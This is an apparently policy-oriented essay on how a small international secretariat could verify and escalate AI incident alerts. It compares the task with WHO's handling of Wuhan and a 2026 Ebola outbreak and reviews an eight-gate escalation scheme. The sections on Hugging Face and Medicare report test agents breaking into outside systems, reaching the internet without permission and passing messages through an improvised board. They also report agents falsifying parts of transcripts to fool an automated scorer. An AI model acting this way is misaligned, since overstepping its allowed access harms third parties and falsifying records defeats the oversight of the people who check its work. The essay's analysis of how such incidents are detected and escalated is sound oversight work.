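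Staff mainly ask how great the risk to human health is, how likely the event is to spread, and whether the available resources might be too small to control it. They consider both likelihood and consequences, and give separate ratings for the country, the region and the world. On 22 May 2026, for example, WHO (2026) rated the risk from an Ebola outbreak as very high in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, high in the region and low globally. WHO had already declared that outbreak an international emergency. This is consistent with the low global rating, because a disease can need a coordinated response among neighbouring states while posing little danger to people on other continents.

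Asking whether resources are adequate means judging the competence of a member state's own health system, which is delicate for an international secretariat to put in writing. Hamblion describes the rapid risk assessment as an internal document that reflects WHO's independent view, although WHO can share it with member states and sends high ratings to the UN's secretariat in New York. WHO now also publishes some of the regional and global assessments. Its list for 2026 had ten by 17 June, eight of which updated earlier versions as information arrived.

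These assessments provide WHO's main advice to the Director-General about convening an emergency committee of outside experts. WHO also includes the results in short bulletins for governments on a secure website. Before posting a bulletin, WHO sends it to the contact point of the country concerned for what Hamblion calls an accuracy check. Public notices take more people, and she estimates that 10 to 50 staff across the three levels help write or clear each one. That would be hard to arrange at 02:00 for an AI alert.

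### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

On 30 December 2019, notices from the health commission in Wuhan, China, about pneumonia of unknown cause leaked onto social media. The next day, the commission published a bulletin reporting 27 cases. WHO's country office in China found it on the commission's website and sent a translation to the regional office in Manila. WHO's screening software also picked up a post about the cases on ProMED, a disease-reporting service run by specialists. WHO therefore received the news by two routes within a day, one of which depended on staff in China who could read the bulletin in Chinese.

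WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and again on 2 January, and set up an incident team before it had an answer. China replied on 3 January that there were 44 cases. On 5 January, five days after the first signal, WHO informed all states through its secure website and published its first notice, which relayed the Chinese investigators' preliminary finding of no evidence of significant spread between people.

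The procedure had worked tolerably well up to that point, since WHO's staff had decided on their own to pursue an unexplained cluster and had obtained an answer. But they could not find out for themselves what the virus was or how it spread. Chinese laboratories had decoded its genome by 3 January, but the authorities did not announce a new coronavirus until 9 January. The genome became public on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without official permission. The Associated Press later reported on internal recordings in which WHO officials complained that China was giving them too little data.

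WHO's early statements on whether the virus spread between people show the difference between relaying a government's findings and judging them. On 14 January WHO tweeted that preliminary Chinese investigations had found no clear evidence of such spread. The same day, one of WHO's own scientists told reporters that limited spread, mainly within families, was possible. Related coronaviruses had spread that way, which supported her view. Her judgement was better than the one WHO relayed, but many more people remember the tweet. China confirmed spread between people on 20 January, the day WHO staff began a short visit to Wuhan.

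Exported cases gave outsiders some independent evidence. Thailand confirmed the first on 13 January, and on 17 January scientists at Imperial College London used three such cases to estimate how many people in Wuhan were ill. Their method was simple:

cases in Wuhan ≈ cases found abroad ÷ (*d* × *t*)

where *d* is a resident's chance of flying abroad on a given day and *t* is the number of days during which a traveller's infection could be found abroad. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from an airport that served 19 million, so *d* was about 0.017%. With *t* at 10 days, each case had about a 0.17% chance of turning up abroad. Three divided by 0.17% is roughly 1,700 cases, when China had confirmed 41.

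The estimate was rough because it relied on only three exported cases and assumed that sick people travel as often as healthy ones. The plausible range ran from about 400 to more than 4,000, but even the low end was ten times the official count. The calculation required only a few laboratory results from other countries and some airline data, so it could be done without China's cooperation.

WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree that the COVID-19 outbreak was an international emergency. The Director-General declared one on 30 January, after the committee's second meeting, when 18 countries outside China had reported cases. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. By then China had acknowledged spread between people and several other countries had cases, so the main obstacle was disagreement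 among the committee's outside experts about how serious the evidence had to be, rather than a lack of evidence.

### Ebola in eastern Congo, 2026

The 2026 Ebola outbreak tested the system under the amended rules. The first known patient, a health worker in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, developed symptoms on 24 April. *The Ebola outbreak started weeks ago, officials say* (Magome, 2026) reports that field tests in Bunia on 30 April were negative for Ebola virus. On 5 May, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness with high mortality in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the same province (WHO, 2026). Four health workers there had died within four days.

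Ancia (2026), in *Update on the outbreak of Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, told journalists that WHO's country representative was in Ituri from 12 May, working on the investigation with the provincial authorities. A rapid response team investigated in Mongbwalu and neighbouring Rwampara on 13 May. The national laboratory in Kinshasa then analysed 13 blood samples and on 15 May confirmed the Bundibugyo virus in eight of them. Congo's health ministry declared an outbreak the same day, by which time there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths.

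The tests in Bunia missed the virus because the laboratory's cartridges could detect only the Zaire strain, one of several related viruses that cause Ebola disease. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, director of the Kinshasa laboratory, said that staff in Bunia set the negative samples aside when they should have sent them to him, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. When samples did reach Kinshasa, they were at 17°C instead of 4°C, and each was too small for a full set of tests.

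The negative result made Ebola less likely, but still far too likely for the laboratory to stop testing. Suppose the staff had put the chance of Ebola at 50% before the test. The Zaire strain had caused 15 of Congo's 16 previous Ebola outbreaks, so they should have assigned about 47% to Zaire, 3% to another strain and 50% to some other illness. If the test was perfectly reliable, a negative result ruled out Zaire and left 3 chances in 53, or about 6%, that the patients had another form of Ebola. That is well above the 1% threshold in the earlier triage example, and sending some tubes to the capital is far less disruptive than raising an international alarm.

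A check for AI agents could fail in the same way. If investigators at the three hospitals had a tool that recognised only one developer's agents, a negative result would not rule out other developers' agents.

Between 5 and 15 May, WHO could judge that the situation was alarming without knowing the cause. Four health workers had died in four days, which suggests an infection that passes from patients to staff. It is unclear whether WHO warned neighbouring governments during those ten days, because its secure bulletins are confidential. A patient from Congo was in a hospital in Kampala, the Ugandan capital, from 11 May, but Uganda confirmed his infection only on 15 May, after he had died. A warning about an unexplained, possibly contagious fever might have helped the hospital's staff.

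WHO moved quickly once it had the laboratory result. On 16 May the Director-General consulted the Congolese and Ugandan governments and determined that the outbreak was an international emergency, which WHO announced on 17 May. MyJoyOnline reports that this was the first time under the Regulations that a Director-General had made that decision without first consulting an emergency committee. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* recounts that the committee met on 19 May and that WHO issued its recommendations on 22 May. WHO said in its notice about the declaration that it was still following up with both countries on their official notifications, so it had evidently decided that it could act before they arrived.

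Congo and Uganda's agreement made this easier. Both had already confirmed cases publicly, so they had little reason to object. If the Director-General and the affected state cannot agree within 48 hours on whether there is an emergency, Article 12 sends the question through the emergency committee's procedure.

| Step | Wuhan | Eastern Congo |
|---|---|---|
| First known patient falls ill | Early December 2019 | 24 April 2026 |
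| WHO receives its first signal | 31 December 2019 | 5 May 2026 |
| Authorities announce which virus it is | 9 January 2020 | 15 May 2026 |
| WHO determines that there is an international emergency | 30 January 2020 | 16 May 2026 |

Getting from WHO's first signal to a named virus took 9 days for Wuhan and 10 for Congo. Both times WHO depended on national laboratories to identify the virus, which more analysts in Geneva could not have done. The delay for Wuhan arose because the Chinese authorities were holding back a result they already had, and the delay for Congo because the laboratory in Bunia lacked the right test. The next step took 21 days for Wuhan and one day for Congo. A new coronavirus might have turned out to be mild, but everyone involved knew what Ebola does, so there was much less left to judge in Congo once the laboratory had named the virus.

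### Before the first signal

WHO described a "critical four-week detection gap" between the first known patient's symptoms and laboratory confirmation, although the dates in the same notice, 25 April and 14 May, are only 19 days apart. The real gap was probably longer than four weeks, because that patient, a health worker in Bunia, was almost certainly not the first person to catch the virus.

Kresge, Kinzelmann and Kew report in *Ebola outbreak likely started months ago, spread undetected in Africa* that Anaïs Legand, WHO's technical lead for this group of diseases, thought the virus had circulated for "a couple of months" before 15 May. The first confirmed death was on 20 April. Investigators have also looked at a February funeral in Mongbwalu where relatives handled the body, but they have not established that the outbreak began there, according to The Standard's *Ebola may have been spreading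 in DRC weeks before it was detected* (2026).

Genetic evidence points to a similar date. ERR's *Kesk-Aafrika ebolapuhang möllas varjatult mitmeid kuid*, an Estonian report on a study in *Nature Medicine*, explains how scientists compared 21 virus genomes from patients in Congo and Uganda. They found 25 mutations that distinguished the samples, nine of them typical of a human enzyme that alters viruses as they multiply. That many enzyme-related mutations suggested that the virus had been spreading between people for months, and the scientists put the first infections in January or February. They cautioned that 21 genomes were too few to fix the date precisely.

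allAfrica's *Congo-Brazzaville* (2026), a report from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, is critical of how the Congolese authorities responded. They were not the only ones to miss it, though. WHO was collecting millions of reports a month from around the world, and nothing in its published account suggests that it noticed the outbreak before 5 May. Kresge and colleagues write that experts later used social media posts to reconstruct how the virus had spread in May, so at least some of the evidence was public. It is much easier to find such posts once an investigator knows which town and which weeks to search.

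There may have been little to find in the earlier months, because doctors mistook early cases for malaria and typhoid, which are common in the region. A local report of another malaria death would not have met any sensible threshold. The most useful change would probably have been a test in Bunia that could detect more than one kind of Ebola. By 11 November, Congo had 11,197 confirmed cases and 5,471 confirmed deaths.

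## Who holds the evidence that would show whether an AI alert is true?

In Wuhan and in eastern Congo, laboratories eventually identified the virus that was making people ill. No laboratory test can show which AI model broke into the three hospital networks, or even that it was a model. Investigators must rely mostly on computer records, and several organisations hold parts of them, each with its own reasons for keeping them private.

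The five main holders of evidence are below, with rough estimates of what each could tell a secretariat about the hospital alert. The estimates assume the holder wants to help and has someone available to answer.

| Holder | Main evidence | Within two hours | Within two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Logs, agents' transcripts, model weights | Whether a quick search finds the hospitals' addresses in its logs | Transcripts of the agents involved, and who started them |
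| Victim | Traces of log-ins, commands and copied files | Whether somebody is inside, and from which addresses | A timeline, and signs of whether agents or people were at work |
| Cloud provider | Records of who rented which computers | Whether the attacking machines are its own | The customer's name, if the law allows |
| Intelligence agencies | Intercepted messages, files on hacking groups | A one-line opinion | A version with some technical detail |
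| The public | Posts, published code, models anyone can use | Reports from other victims | Experiments on public models |

### The developer's records

The developer's transcripts can provide stronger evidence than any other holder has. A transcript records, step by step, what an agent read, how it reasoned and which commands it ran. If the transcripts show the developer's agents running commands on the hospitals' machines, all three claims in the alert are almost certainly true.

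In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of escalation criteria on ten AI incidents and found what they call "detection asymmetry". For most types of incident, almost nobody except the developer can see the early signs, and developers have the least incentive to report them. But the developer often can't see the harm that follows. It might notice an agent logging in to an unfamiliar server without knowing that a hospital ward depends on it, while the ward's staff see only that their screens have gone dark.

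If the developer searches its logs and finds nothing, that proves much less. Agents can reach a hospital through other companies' machines, in which case the hospital's address may never appear in the developer's logs. The developer also has no logs of agents that a thief runs on copied weights, or that anyone runs on a downloaded open-weight model. The logs it does have may be too large to search in two hours. When OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, searched its own tests for misbehaviour in the summer of 2026, the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

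Transcripts can also be wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) studied OpenAI's agents after the break-in at Hugging Face. It found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than human investigators. A secretariat should still compare transcripts with records the agents could not have touched, such as the victim's own.

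### What victims and cloud providers can add

The hospitals can settle the first claim, that somebody is inside their networks, almost by themselves. Their IT staff can see log-ins from unfamiliar addresses and files that no employee moved. Telling AI agents from people is harder because both can type the same commands, but the number and speed of the actions help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of separate actions across a swarm of short-lived machines, which no team of people could have carried out by hand. Ordinary automated hacking tools are also fast, so speed alone would not raise the duty officer's confidence from 70% to certainty.

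Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and used AI to analyse them in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender quoting an attack from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Few hospitals have engineers who could do this at short notice. A secretariat could keep a suitable model ready and analyse victims' logs for them. This would take only a few specialists and no access to developers' secrets. Hospitals would still have to agree to hand over logs that may contain patients' data.

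A cloud provider rents out computers and knows which customer was using each one at a given minute. Once the hospitals report the addresses the intruders came from, a provider could recognise its own machines within minutes. It might well refuse to give an international body the customer's name without a court order, but it could probably suspend the machines before a court issued one, which would help the hospitals more.

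Outside records of this sort helped Hugging Face reconstruct about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. According to the company's later technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company matched its own logs with logs from a separate service where the agents had run code. The earliest actions came two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, so its own logs alone would probably have missed much of the preparation.

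### Intelligence agencies and the public

Some events leave no useful trace in any AI company's records. In one case that Gomez and colleagues examined, influence campaigns funded by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, used AI to write fake news articles. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the campaigns. Gomez and colleagues conclude that investigators would not have spotted the pattern even if every developer had pooled its data.

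For the hospital alert, an agency might know that a criminal gang had been planning to attack hospitals with rented agents. But it would rarely explain how it knew, so the secretariat could not check the claim and would have to treat it as one government's opinion. If two allied agencies agreed, they might both be relying on the same intercepted message.

Public evidence is the easiest to get. Within two hours, staff could search for other hospitals reporting the same trouble and check whether anyone had posted stolen files. Outsiders can sometimes confirm a weakness quickly. In another of the ten cases, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. A secretariat would need the owner's permission to attempt a similar test.

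Staff could also spend two days testing whether any public model could carry out such an intrusion. A successful test would not show that the model was responsible, and the tests would not cover models that developers keep for internal use. Even when an incident happens entirely in public, no one may learn who was responsible. Gomez and colleagues describe a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer after he rejected its work. Its operator and the model it ran on remain unidentified.

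### Why there is no AI version of an air filter

The isotopes in the ruthenium detected over Europe in 2017 indicated what kind of plant it came from. A command found on a hospital server carries no comparable evidence of which model wrote it, because models from two developers can produce the same command and one model can produce commands in many styles.

Laboratory tests also have error rates that scientists can measure on samples they already understand. The Ebola test in Bunia had a blind spot that experts knew about and could allow for. There seems to be no comparable collection of AI intrusions with known culprits for trying out a test for agents, so nobody could tell the duty officer how often such a test was wrong.

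The nearest substitute is a match between records that two organisations kept separately. If a stolen password turns up in both the victim's investigation and the developer's, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI found out what its agents had done through a match like this in July 2026.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the attack. In late May, one of its teams noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. According to the company's technical report, responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

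A second alert came on 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. This time responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline and rebuilt it, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board or realise how significant it was that the agents were communicating.

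AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July and remained active there until 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion early in the week of 13 July and disclosed it on 16 July. By then it had informed law enforcement and knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it did not know which model powered the agents or who was running them.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Apparently neither company yet suspected that the intruder was OpenAI's own test. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert about agents in its research network, and the staff who investigated saw no connection with Hugging Face.

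The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials, but it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

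Parts of OpenAI's account changed over the next five weeks. OpenAI (2026) first described one of the models as "pre-release", then explained on 28 July that it was an internal prototype never meant for release. It also first said that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The first statement did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. But it was correct about who had been attacked and whose agents did it, the two facts a duty officer would have needed most.

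The full reports came out on 26 August, 44 days after the intrusion ended. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts OpenAI's report at 37 pages and the independent one at 91. It also reports that OpenAI had asked the independent investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so most of what the public knows about the earlier alerts comes from OpenAI. METR, the research group that employs two of the investigators, has since said that a thorough inquiry would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models and search their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A secretariat could not get all of that in two days, but it would not need it to decide whether to send a warning.

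Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. On 27 June, its on-call staff had better access to the evidence than any secretariat would have, and they let the test continue. If a secretariat had phoned OpenAI that day, the company would probably have said, sincerely, that everything was under control.

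A secretariat could have helped more by comparing records. Suppose that on 16 July Hugging Face had sent a trusted desk the server names, accounts and credentials from its investigation, and the desk had passed them to the large developers' security teams. OpenAI might have recognised its own server name within hours instead of four days later. This assumes that Hugging Face had already found that name, but the published reports don't give the date. The desk would need a secure mailbox and very few staff, including somebody who knows which details to send and which to hold back.

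### When the victim does not notice

In the Australian case, the developer seems to have been the only party that knew anything was wrong. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Nothing in the documents Information Age describes suggests that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, had noticed on its own.

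OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, it emailed Services Australia at an address for security tips from the public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Ongoing validation is a reason to say less in a first message, but a poor reason to send nothing for four weeks.

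The government was slow too. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. On Monday 14 September, they began testing whether the reported weakness was real. Information Age reports that the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only nine days after the email. If a secretariat had asked the institute about the portal on 15 September, the institute would have answered honestly that it knew of no problem.

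| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | 11 July | 18 June |
| Victim notices by itself | Between 13 and 16 July | No sign that it did |
| Developer learns that its agents did it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Developer tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learns of the developer's role | 21 July | Late September |
| Days from entry until the developer tells the victim | 9 | 84 |

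A reporting deadline would remove only part of this delay. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then examine the model and the developer's documents. In the Medicare case, this would have cut the 29 days between discovery and notice to one. The 55 days before 12 August would have remained, because the deadline starts only at discovery. Ortega also limits his proposal to models that the public can use, so as written it would not have covered the internal agent that entered the portal.

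### How much a check is worth

Australian minister Katy Gallagher said the mailbox that received OpenAI's email also attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Any desk that accepts alerts from strangers will have the same problem. When most alerts are false, one that passes a fairly good check is still probably false.

Suppose that 1 alert in 50 is true, and that the secretariat has a check, such as a call to the victim's IT department, that passes 90% of true alerts and 10% of false ones. These figures are invented, since nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Out of 5,000 alerts, 100 are true and 4,900 are false.

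| Alerts remaining | True | Untrue | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 4,900 | 2% |
| After passing one check | 90 | 490 | 16% |
| After passing two independent checks | 81 | 49 | 62% |
| After passing three independent checks | 73 | 5 | 94% |

The first check removes nine-tenths of the 4,900 untrue alerts, but the 490 left still far outnumber the 90 true ones. The second check removes nine-tenths of those 490, leaving 49 untrue alerts and 81 true ones. Each check multiplies the odds that an alert is true by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, so the odds rise from 1:49 to 9:49 and then to 81:49.

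Each check also rejects some true alerts. After two checks, 19 of the original 100 true alerts have failed at least one, so a desk that acted only after an alert passed both would miss those 19 emergencies.

The 62% assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that an untrue alert that passes the first is no more likely than any other untrue alert to pass the second. A second answer from the same developer is rarely independent of its first. The same staff would probably search the same logs, and a faulty log that misled them the first time would mislead them again. Suppose the second answer confirms 95% of the true alerts that passed the first check and 80% of the untrue ones. About 86 of the 90 true alerts and 392 of the 490 untrue ones would remain, so the share that are true would rise only from 16% to 18%. A call to one of the hospitals or to the cloud provider would add much more,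 because their records don't depend on the developer's.

A developer's denial can be weighed in the same way. For the hospital alert, the duty officer put the chance that the developer runs the agents at 50%, if they are agents. Suppose that the developer is honest, but that if the agents are its own, it has only a 30% chance of finding them within two hours. It would then report finding nothing 70% of the time if they are its agents and every time if they are not. After a denial at 04:00, the probability is

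(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 41%

which is not much lower than before. After two days of searching, the developer might have a 90% chance of finding its own agents, and the same denial would bring the probability down to about 9%. The secretariat should therefore ask what the developer searched and for how long, and write that down next to the answer.

### When to act on what is known

The duty officer still has to decide whether 16% or 62% is high enough to act on. Under the rule from the first section, the threshold for acting is *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a miss.

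Each possible action has its own threshold. Suppose a false warning leads hospitals to disconnect some machines and postpone operations, at a cost of €1 million, while failing to warn them of a real attack costs €20 million. The threshold for warning them is then 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. Suppose also that a needless escalation does €10 million of harm, mostly by making governments slower to respond next time, while failing to escalate a real emergency does €30 million. The threshold for escalating is then 10/(10 + 30), or 25%.

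With these figures, an unchecked alert, at 2%, does not justify warning the hospitals or escalating. If the alert passes one check, the probability rises to 16%, and the officer should warn the hospitals but not escalate, and should look for a second, independent check. If the alert passes that too, the probability reaches 62% and the officer should escalate. If it fails the second check, the probability returns to 2%, because a failure on this particular check exactly cancels a pass, and the officer should withdraw the warning.

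The hospital alert starts well above 2% because it came from a registered contact point and three hospitals can confirm the intrusion. An anonymous email making the same claims would start far lower, even if the claims were true.

The result depends heavily on *M*, which is the hardest number to estimate. If failing to warn would cost €200 million instead of €20 million, the threshold for warning drops to about 0.5%. The secretariat would then have to warn hospitals about every unchecked alert it received, and hospitals would soon stop reading the warnings. Member states would do better to agree on rough values for *F* and *M* in advance than to leave an officer to guess them when an alert arrives at night.

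## Can agreed criteria let a small staff rank severity quickly?

Besides agreeing on how harmful errors would be, member states could agree in advance on what makes an event severe and write the criteria as questions that an officer answers in a fixed order. Experts would still have to draft the questions, but they could take months to do it, and the duty officer would need less expertise. Health officials and nuclear regulators already use such schemes.

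### The four questions of Annex 2

Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations helps national officials decide whether to notify WHO of an event. *Global Public Health Security* lists its four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international trade or travel?

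An official who answers yes to at least two of the questions must notify WHO. The official can skip the questions for smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS, because a single case of any of these requires notification.

An official can answer the questions even when nobody knows the cause. The deaths of the four health workers in Mongbwalu were both serious and unusual, so an official could have answered yes to two of the questions well before the laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus.

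Officials can still disagree about what counts as serious. In 2009, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues sent ten invented events to the national offices that report to WHO, in 193 states, and 74% replied (*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, 2011). For the six events that most offices would have reported, the median share giving the majority answer was 80%. For the other four it was only 55%, so two offices picked at random would have agreed about half the time.

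Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) tested whether Annex 2 gives the right answers in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*. An investigator applied Annex 2 to 175 past disease events, using only information available at the time. Three experts who did not know the investigator's answers then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

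| Result under Annex 2 | Of international concern | Not of international concern |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | 44 | 80 |
| Do not notify | 2 | 49 |

The scheme flagged 44 of the 46 events of international concern, but also 80 of the 129 others. A flag was weak evidence, since about 26% of all events were of international concern, compared with 35% of flagged ones. The absence of a flag was much more informative, because only 2 of the 51 unflagged events were of international concern. Annex 2 is therefore good for setting events aside, but it does little to rank the ones it flags.

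The investigator's answers matched the experts' for 96% of events on trade and travel restrictions, 81% on international spread, 58% on whether the event was unusual, and only 50% on whether it was serious. The low agreement on seriousness is discouraging for judging severity by questionnaire. Whether an outbreak is serious often depends on how it will develop, and the investigator had only the early reports.

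Edelstein and colleagues point out that their investigator applied the criteria strictly to every event, whereas real officials would first drop the least worrying ones. That screening would make a flag more informative, but the process would still rely partly on the expertise of the official who chooses which events to assess against the criteria. They suggest training those officials and defining "serious" and "unusual" more tightly if WHO starts receiving too many notifications.

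Officials do seem to use the scheme. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 76% of respondents said they had based their decisions to notify mostly or completely on Annex 2. Only 5% had ever decided against notifying WHO of a possible emergency, and one reason they gave was "maybe fear of its impact", which better wording in Annex 2 would not remove.

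### INES and the Fukushima rating

Annex 2 has only two results, but the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) ranks events by severity. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990 so that officials could use a single number to tell the public how serious an event was. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Officials in the country concerned separately rate the radiation that reached people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and the failure of safety measures, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the event's level.

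For the worst accidents, the rating depends on how much radioactive material escaped, expressed as the amount of iodine-131 that would do the same harm. A release of hundreds to thousands of terabecquerels is level 5, thousands to tens of thousands is level 6, and anything above several tens of thousands is level 7.

Japan's regulator rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 on 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami, and raised it to level 5 on 18 March. By then the French regulator had already said publicly that it considered the accident a level 6. On 12 April Japan raised its rating to level 7, the same as Chernobyl. It had estimated that 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,100 of caesium-137 had escaped. INES counts each terabecquerel of caesium-137 as 40 of iodine-131, so the total was

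130,000 + 40 × 6,100 = 374,000 terabecquerels

which is far above the threshold for level 7. Most of this material had escaped in March. The accident was not getting worse when the rating jumped by two levels, but the regulator finally had an estimate of the release. Its specialists knew the scale well, and for a month that did not help them much.

A government that waited for the level 7 rating before evacuating anyone would have acted a month late. The IAEA advises countries not to base emergency action on INES, and has a separate set of emergency classes for that purpose. Under these classes, an operator can declare a General Emergency based on conditions inside the plant, before any radioactive material has escaped. A secretariat triaging AI alerts would need similar criteria that an officer can apply before the damage is known.

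### Eight gates for AI incidents

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme of this kind for AI. It draws on European and Californian law and on the incident rules of other fields, including public health, finance and nuclear safety. The paper is the first version of *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*.

An incident can end in one of three ways. Escalating means mobilising other countries. An "Alert", in their vocabulary, means sharing information or offering technical help, so it is closer to a warning than to an incoming message. Discarding means taking no international action. The officer works through eight gates:

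1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident? The officer records high, medium or low confidence, and discards the incident only if the answer is a reasonably confident no. Doubtful cases stay open while someone looks for more evidence.
2. Does the incident belong to an excluded field, such as defence? Some laws have such exclusions, but the proposed scheme has none.
3. Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, without confirmation that the copy is contained? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down? Any yes means escalating immediately, even if no harm has occurred.
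4. Does the incident share a root cause with a recent one? "Recent" means about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar use or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. If there is a match, the officer adds up the harm and treats the incidents as one.
5. Has harm occurred in one of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss or privacy, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? If both are true, the officer escalates.
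6. Has harm occurred in at least two countries? If so, the officer escalates. If harm is spreading across borders but has not yet occurred in a second country, the officer escalates if stopping it requires action abroad or if the harm is irreversible, and otherwise issues an Alert.
7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences for others? If so, the officer escalates.
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other AI systems may share? If the harm would have been severe, the officer issues an Alert. The officer discards everything else.

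Gate 3 works like the Annex 2 list of diseases, which Gomez and colleagues call its clearest precedent. Gate 3 avoids the problem that INES had at Fukushima, because a developer may discover the theft of its model's weights months before anyone uses them to do harm.

Gate 6 has the opposite weakness, because it has no minimum severity. Suppose a customer-service program overcharges a few people in France and a few in Belgium. The harm is too minor to escalate at gate 5, but gate 6 sends it to governments because it occurred in two countries. Applied literally, the rule would escalate many small faults in any popular product. Member states could easily fix this by adding a minimum level of harm, and the scheme deliberately leaves threshold values for its users to set.

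### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues put ten incidents through the gates. Five escalated, two ended as Alerts and three in discarding.

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding gate |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | 5 |
| Users of xAI's Grok create sexualised images of real people without consent | Escalate | 6 |
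| Chatbot users in many countries suffer psychological harm | Escalate | 6 |
| Russian military intelligence funds an influence campaign that uses AI | Escalate | 5 |
| A linked network seeds the web with propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | 5 |
| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook | Alert | 8 |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer | Alert | 8 |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | 1 |
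| Israel's army reportedly uses AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | 2 |
| A ChatGPT user whose violent chats OpenAI had flagged carries out a school shooting | Discard | 1 |

Most of these outcomes seem reasonable. The ricin plot failed gate 1 because nobody had evidence that AI was involved, and a check in the paper showed that it would have escalated at gate 3 if AI had helped make the poison. The Gaza case is odder because the test discarded it as military, although the scheme is supposed to have no excluded fields and the paper estimated the case's severity at level 5. The paper suggests that such cases should perhaps go to another body instead of disappearing from the record.

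The severity ratings also vary within the paper. The psychological harm is rated level 4 in the summary of test results, but the main text says it did not reach level 4 in any category. Gate 5 catches the Grok images in one passage and gate 6 catches them in another. The gate that escalated the espionage case also differs between the paper's two versions. The outcomes were the same each time, but a secretariat has to give governments its reasons as well as its conclusion. A duty officer working at night is unlikely to apply the gates consistently if the people who designed them cannot.

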